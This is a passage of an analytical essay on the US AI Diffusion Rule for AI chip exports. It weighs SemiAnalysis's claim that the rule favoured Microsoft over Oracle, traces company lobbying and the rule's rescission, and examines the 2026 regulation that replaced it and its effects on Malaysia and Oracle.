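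The two accounts may refer to different things. BIS published an interim final rule and took comments for 120 days afterwards, so companies could not formally respond to a proposal first. But industry officials told Lin and Ward that drafts had circulated in Washington, and Glueck publicly attacked the proposal on 19 December, more than three weeks before its release.

Neither account shows whether Microsoft had special influence. If the White House is right about the ten months, a company could have used private meetings to ask for favours without its competitors finding out. If Oracle is right that there was no consultation, it is hard to see how Microsoft could have obtained the rule through the normal process, though officials might have consulted only some companies. Showing capture would require more specific evidence, such as a proposal from Microsoft that BIS then adopted, and none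 of these news reports identifies such a proposal.

Glueck described only one change between drafts in detail, and it went against Microsoft's later requests. He wrote that a leaked draft had 20 countries in Tier 1 and that BIS removed Switzerland and Poland before publishing the rule. In February, Microsoft complained that both countries were in Tier 2, using its $700 million expansion in Poland as its main example. Microsoft could still have built in both countries as a UVEU, so the change may not have hurt it much. But a company that controlled the text would presumably have kept them in Tier 1.

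Glueck also had a reason to look for a competitor's influence, because Oracle stood to lose so much. But when he speculated about where BIS had got its allocations, he named three think tanks: RAND, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Center for American Progress. He gave no evidence, but his claim is still relevant to how much weight to give the panel, because Heim worked at RAND and Goodrich advised it.

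### What Microsoft asked for after the release

Microsoft's first public response was mild. On 13 January its president, Brad Smith, said he was confident that Microsoft could "comply fully" with the security requirements and still serve its customers around the world, according to Swanson. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" the same day.

Smith's statement fits SemiAnalysis's argument that Microsoft could live with the rule more easily than other companies. But he did not endorse the rule, and he may have been trying to reassure Tier 2 customers that Microsoft could still supply them.

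Six weeks later Smith was much more critical. In a post of 27 February, Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (2025), he said the rule would become "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector" if the administration left it unchanged. His main complaint was that customers in Tier 2 worried Microsoft would not be able to sell them enough computing capacity in future, and he thought they would look to China instead. Jassy made a similar argument the same day, saying American companies would lose business and relationships to countries that could supply the chips, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft urges Trump administration to relax chip export curbs* (2025).

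Smith asked the government to drop the rule's quantitative caps and stop putting friendly countries in a second tier. But he wanted to keep the requirement that advanced chips go to certified, secure data centers, along with strict obligations on their operators to prevent diversion and stop adversaries from using advanced AI services. He also asked for more resources for the Commerce Department so that it could approve companies faster and enforce the rule better.

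In *Winning the AI Race*, his written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May, Smith (2025) again asked for an end to the caps and supported "qualitative standards for secure datacenter deployments". He compared the situation to telecommunications, where Huawei's subsidized equipment had become the backbone of many countries' networks. He was still warning against overly restrictive export controls in July, after the government had dropped the rule, as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Microsoft President Hopes US Builds on AI Chip Deal With UAE* (2025).

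Neither the post nor the testimony mentions Malaysia, although SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft's plans there to reach the 7% limit. Smith listed nine countries as examples of friends in Tier 2, including Singapore, Indonesia and India. The lists were not exhaustive, and the omission does not show that SemiAnalysis was wrong about Microsoft's plans. But Smith's public argument was about customers' confidence across many countries, and he never said that Microsoft was about to exceed a limit.

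Oracle's Glueck said the government should pull the rule "entirely" and publish a proposal that companies could comment on before it took effect. He did not object to export controls on China, and he called the ban on chips for Tier 3 appropriate. Oracle and Microsoft agreed about China and the caps but disagreed about the security requirements. Smith wanted to keep them, while Glueck thought it was expensive to apply a government standard to commercial data centers.

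Microsoft was asking the government to abolish the quantitative limits, which would have removed much of the advantage that SemiAnalysis described. Oracle could have kept its planned share of chips in Malaysia, and local cloud companies would no longer have had to share a country cap. Microsoft's request makes it hard to argue that it had obtained the limits to hold back competitors.

The security standards are a better reason for suspicion, because they would still have favoured large companies. Microsoft could have believed that the standards prevented smuggling and also expected them to help it commercially. Even so, Microsoft's request to keep part of the published rule is not evidence that it wrote the rule.

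### Why a company might oppose a rule that hurts its rivals more

Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, asked the panel why Google, Amazon and Microsoft did not support a rule that could eliminate many of their competitors. He suggested that a country like Brunei would have to buy cloud services from Amazon instead of building its own with Nvidia's help.

One answer is that companies care about their sales as well as their market share. Suppose customers in Tier 2 would spend $100 billion on cloud computing without the rule, $30 billion of it with Microsoft. If the rule cut the total to $60 billion but raised Microsoft's share to 45%, Microsoft's sales would fall to $27 billion. Its competitors would lose far more, with their sales falling from $70 billion to $33 billion, but Microsoft would still be better off without the rule. This invented example depends on the market shrinking. If total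 spending held steady and large clouds picked up the business that others lost, as SemiAnalysis thought might happen with chip shipments, Microsoft would gain.

Goodrich answered that businesses dislike oversight. He could not think of an industry that had welcomed new rules covering most of its business. Carmakers initially opposed seatbelts, and companies said they could not operate under the US law against bribing foreign officials. They later complied. By this reasoning, Microsoft might object to the inspections, reports and limits on where it could build even if it expected the rule to give it an advantage over Oracle.

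The panel also doubted that the companies' complaints reflected real losses. In the edited transcript, one speaker, probably Goodrich, advises listeners to watch what companies tell their shareholders. Some had called a regulation catastrophic and then told investors that it would have no effect. No company had yet warned its shareholders about this rule. That was weak evidence so soon after the release, as the speaker acknowledged, because companies needed time to revise their forecasts.

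Heim had never seen such a public backlash against export controls, and he wondered whether companies were protesting because the rule would hurt them financially or because a new administration was about to take office and might drop it. The second reason could explain Microsoft's change of tone, since Smith made his restrained statement a week before President Biden left office and criticized the rule after President Trump took office. It does not explain why Microsoft would have lobbied against the rule before its release, as Dangor reported.

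Microsoft's opposition is good evidence that it did not want this version of the rule, but it does not show that the rule would have hurt Microsoft more than its competitors. SemiAnalysis could be wrong to call the rule capture by Microsoft even if it is right about who would gain market share.

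## How the report was received and what happened next

A month after SemiAnalysis published its article, Harithas built much of his CSIS paper on its data. He did not repeat the charge of regulatory capture. The phrase appears in his paper only in the title of SemiAnalysis's article, which he lists as a source for his charts.

### What Harithas took from SemiAnalysis

Harithas used SemiAnalysis's chip conversions to argue that the caps were tighter than they looked. He converted a rounded country cap of 50,000 H100s into 21,987 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,192 GB300s. Using the research group Epoch AI's estimate that the performance of AI hardware doubled every 1.9 years, he projected that the cap would cover only about 6,400 of the chips on sale by 2027.

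This repeats the flaw in SemiAnalysis's illustration, because the 6,400 chips would have the same rated performance as 50,000 H100s. Harithas also suggested revising the limits every year as American clusters grew, which would have helped keep Tier 2 countries from falling behind.

He also used SemiAnalysis's capacity forecasts to work out which countries would win and lose. He expected Malaysia to suffer most, followed by India, where Reliance Industries was planning a 3-gigawatt campus for Nvidia's newest chips. He thought the United Arab Emirates would welcome the rule. The country had already spent months negotiating with Washington over deals such as Microsoft's partnership with G42, and its companies were well placed to get NVEU status. That may be another reason SemiAnalysis expected G42 to be unaffected.

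Harithas expected Australia to gain the most of any Tier 1 country. SemiAnalysis's data showed about 3 gigawatts of planned capacity there. Australia also had plenty of energy and three large developers that specialized in building for hyperscalers, so he thought it could take over demand that Malaysia could no longer serve. He did not estimate how much of that demand would move, and ByteDance, for one, could have stayed in Malaysia by renting from an American cloud provider.

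Harithas agreed with SemiAnalysis that the rule would push Tier 2 countries towards American clouds, and thought those countries would find it hard to leave. Once customers had built their applications around Nvidia's software and one cloud's services, switching to a supplier like Huawei would mean moving their data and retraining their staff. He expected the cost of switching to become prohibitive over time.

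But Harithas presented this lock-in as the government's strategy for success. He was mainly interested in the advantage the United States would gain over China, whereas SemiAnalysis described Microsoft, Amazon and Google gaining an advantage over their competitors. He also counted neoclouds from Tier 1 countries among the beneficiaries, which fits poorly with the idea of a rule made for those three companies.

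He doubted that the lock-in would last. Well-funded Tier 2 countries might design their own chips for particular industrial uses, or build on open models from China, if they resented depending on Washington. He recommended a new tier with higher caps for countries that had already invested heavily in data centers. He also thought the Trump administration would probably keep and expand the rule, which proved wrong within three months.

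Harithas gave no separate estimate of Malaysia's capacity, so his paper does not independently support SemiAnalysis's forecasts. Glueck made a similar argument about large domestic companies three weeks after SemiAnalysis but did not cite its article. Neither he nor Harithas disputed SemiAnalysis's numbers, but this is weak evidence that they were accurate, because outsiders could not see the site-by-site data behind them.

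### The end of the rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, BIS announced that it would rescind it. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told enforcement staff not to apply it, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

This meant that SemiAnalysis's forecasts were never tested. No country ran into an enforced cap, and no company had to move chips to meet the 7% limit. The four months before the announcement provide little evidence either, because companies knew that shipments since January might count towards their limits but also that a new president might drop the scheme.

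### Oracle's growth after May 2025

Seven weeks after the announcement, SemiAnalysis published an article by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues on how Oracle was winning the AI computing market. They wrote that Oracle's cloud business was "greatly outpacing expectations". Oracle had agreed to lease about 880 megawatts in Abilene, Texas, to serve OpenAI. Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, expected the company to sign more than $130 billion of contracts over the following year.

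They thought investors were overlooking Oracle's relationship with ByteDance, which in their view had helped make Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, the centre of the world's second-largest AI hub. They expected the two companies' largest shared cluster to reach 600–700 megawatts within a year, and possibly 2 gigawatts by 2028. By comparison, Harithas had expected ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts in all of Malaysia by 2027.

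The free part of the June article does not mention the AI Diffusion Rule or SemiAnalysis's earlier prediction that Oracle would lose the most from it. BIS had already dropped the rule, so Oracle's success does not refute that prediction. It is also unclear whether SemiAnalysis ever expected Oracle to shrink. In February 2025, when the rule was still due to take effect, the firm forecast a steep rise in Oracle's capital spending. Oracle could have lost more than its competitors and still grown quickly.

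The June figures help show whether Oracle's growth in the United States would have solved its problem with the 7% limit. To place 100 megawatts in one Tier 2 country, a company needed about 1,330 megawatts elsewhere. If power is a fair guide to computing power, the entire Abilene site would have allowed Oracle about 66 megawatts in Malaysia, roughly a tenth of the cluster it shared with ByteDance.

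To keep a 600–700 megawatt cluster in Malaysia, Oracle would have needed between 8.6 and 10 gigawatts of capacity worldwide. If only half of the cluster counted as Oracle's, Oracle would still have needed at least 4.3 gigawatts, roughly twice the new capacity it had committed to by January 2025. Domestic growth would have helped, but not nearly fast enough.

These calculations are rough. Abilene was getting newer chips with more rated performance per watt, so its power use understates how much it would have raised Oracle's allowance. Oracle and ByteDance may also have planned a larger cluster once the limit was gone. But the gap is wide enough to make SemiAnalysis's January claim about Oracle plausible.

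Oracle might have reduced the damage by following ByteDance into several Tier 2 countries. SemiAnalysis expected ByteDance to expand in Europe and Latin America as well as Southeast Asia, renting from local AI clouds in each region. But Oracle would then have lost some of the benefit of DayOne, the developer that could build a data center in Southeast Asia and bring it to full operation in under a year.

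### What replaced the rule

The AI Diffusion Rule stayed on the books for the next year and a half but was not enforced. The May 2025 announcement did not formally rescind it, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, decided that the press release was itself a rule, so BIS should have submitted it to Congress before it could take effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The decision probably had little practical effect, because GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything (Rosenbaum and Levitt, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026).

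BIS had tried to replace the rule earlier that year. It sent a replacement for White House review on 26 February and then withdrew it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a blog post on the withdrawal notice of 13 March. A news report reposted on the semiconductor forum SemiWiki describes what was probably the same draft. Under that draft, if one company wanted more than 200,000 GB300s in one country, the host government would have had to make security promises and invest in American AI.

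That threshold equals about 758,000 H100s, or 15 times the old cap for a whole country. The threshold was fixed, so it would have applied equally to Oracle and Microsoft, however many chips each had at home. The draft would have removed the feature of the AI Diffusion Rule that hurt Oracle most, at least for the largest sites.

On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that it was still enforcing the older licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent, wherever outside the United States they received the chips. It also told legitimate data center operators, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that they could keep using their chips until further notice. ByteDance could therefore go on renting chips from Oracle in Malaysia. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to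 the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

BIS finally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule in a regulation that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. The regulation also restores the licence requirements that covered Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates before 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Other former Tier 2 countries, such as Poland and Switzerland, are in neither group.

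The new regulation favours American clouds in Malaysia more openly than the AI Diffusion Rule did. It requires local companies, but not American ones, to apply for a licence. Under the old rule, even Microsoft would have needed UVEU status. Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, called the exclusion from the licence requirement a carve-out for US hyperscalers.

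However, the exclusion is open to companies other than hyperscalers. It depends on where a company is based, and Morrison Foerster mentions no limit tied to the company's size or its share of computing power at home, so Oracle and CoreWeave can benefit as well as Microsoft. SemiAnalysis's complaint that US policy disadvantaged foreign clouds therefore applies to the new regulation too, but its argument about Oracle and the 7% limit does not.

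### The new limit on Chinese customers

Oracle faces a different problem under the November regulation. An exporter needs a licence to supply chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center providing more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s or 200 GB300s, to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Data centers that operate as a single linked system count together toward this threshold.

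The cluster that SemiAnalysis expected Oracle and ByteDance to share would be far above this threshold. Even if each H100 required three times its own power use, to allow for other equipment, 600 megawatts could run about 286,000 of them. Operators that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The regulation's exception for commercial recommender systems might cover some of ByteDance's work for TikTok.

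Patel and colleagues had anticipated something like this. They wrote in January 2025 that the AI Diffusion Rule deliberately let companies such as ByteDance keep renting from American clouds, because the US wanted them to depend on those clouds so that cutting them off later would be "relatively easy". The US has now given itself a way to cut them off, although BIS can still grant licences and has yet to show how strict it will be.

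The change could hurt Oracle at a bad time. Scott (2026) reported in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Faces China Chip Rule* that the company's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from $11.8 billion in the 2024 financial year to minus $23.7 billion in 2026. In their June 2025 article, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had already noted many open questions about the financial returns on Oracle's AI business. Oracle's contracts have required heavy spending, which would be harder to recover if the company lost a customer as large as ByteDance.

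Malaysia kept attracting investors until the new regulation arrived. According to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026), data centers and cloud computing accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, or 35% of the national total. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that projects with many Chinese customers could now have trouble raising money. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project thought that up to half of the future capacity signed for in Southeast Asia might never materialize.

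SemiAnalysis had warned of stranded capacity in Malaysia in the subtitle of its January 2025 article. If the former manager is right, some capacity will be stranded, but for a different reason. The AI Diffusion Rule would have left local cloud providers short of chips, while the November regulation threatens the Chinese demand that many site operators were counting on. The estimate comes from one unnamed person, who also said that operators, to lock in the price, had reserved more electricity than they might need. Some of the capacity they signed for may therefore never have had firm customers.

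### Microsoft's position in late 2026

Microsoft has gained in Malaysia but lost in the Gulf. It could lease space in Malaysia that Chinese customers give up, as long as it does not fill that space with Chinese customers of its own. It would not need a licence, and it is not subject to the 7% limit that SemiAnalysis had expected to hold it back.

Microsoft has lost the chance of a single authorization through UVEU status in the United Arab Emirates. It still needs licences there, because the new exclusion for American companies covers only the five countries that BIS added in November.

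Microsoft has also been renting AI chips from other companies. NScale, a British neocloud, planned to provide it with 200,000 GB300s at four sites in the United States and Europe, according to the report on SemiWiki. The 7% limit was based on chips a company owned, so the chips Microsoft rented from NScale might not have raised its allowance in Malaysia. SemiAnalysis does not explain in the free part of the January article how it treated rented chips when it put Microsoft "right up against the line".
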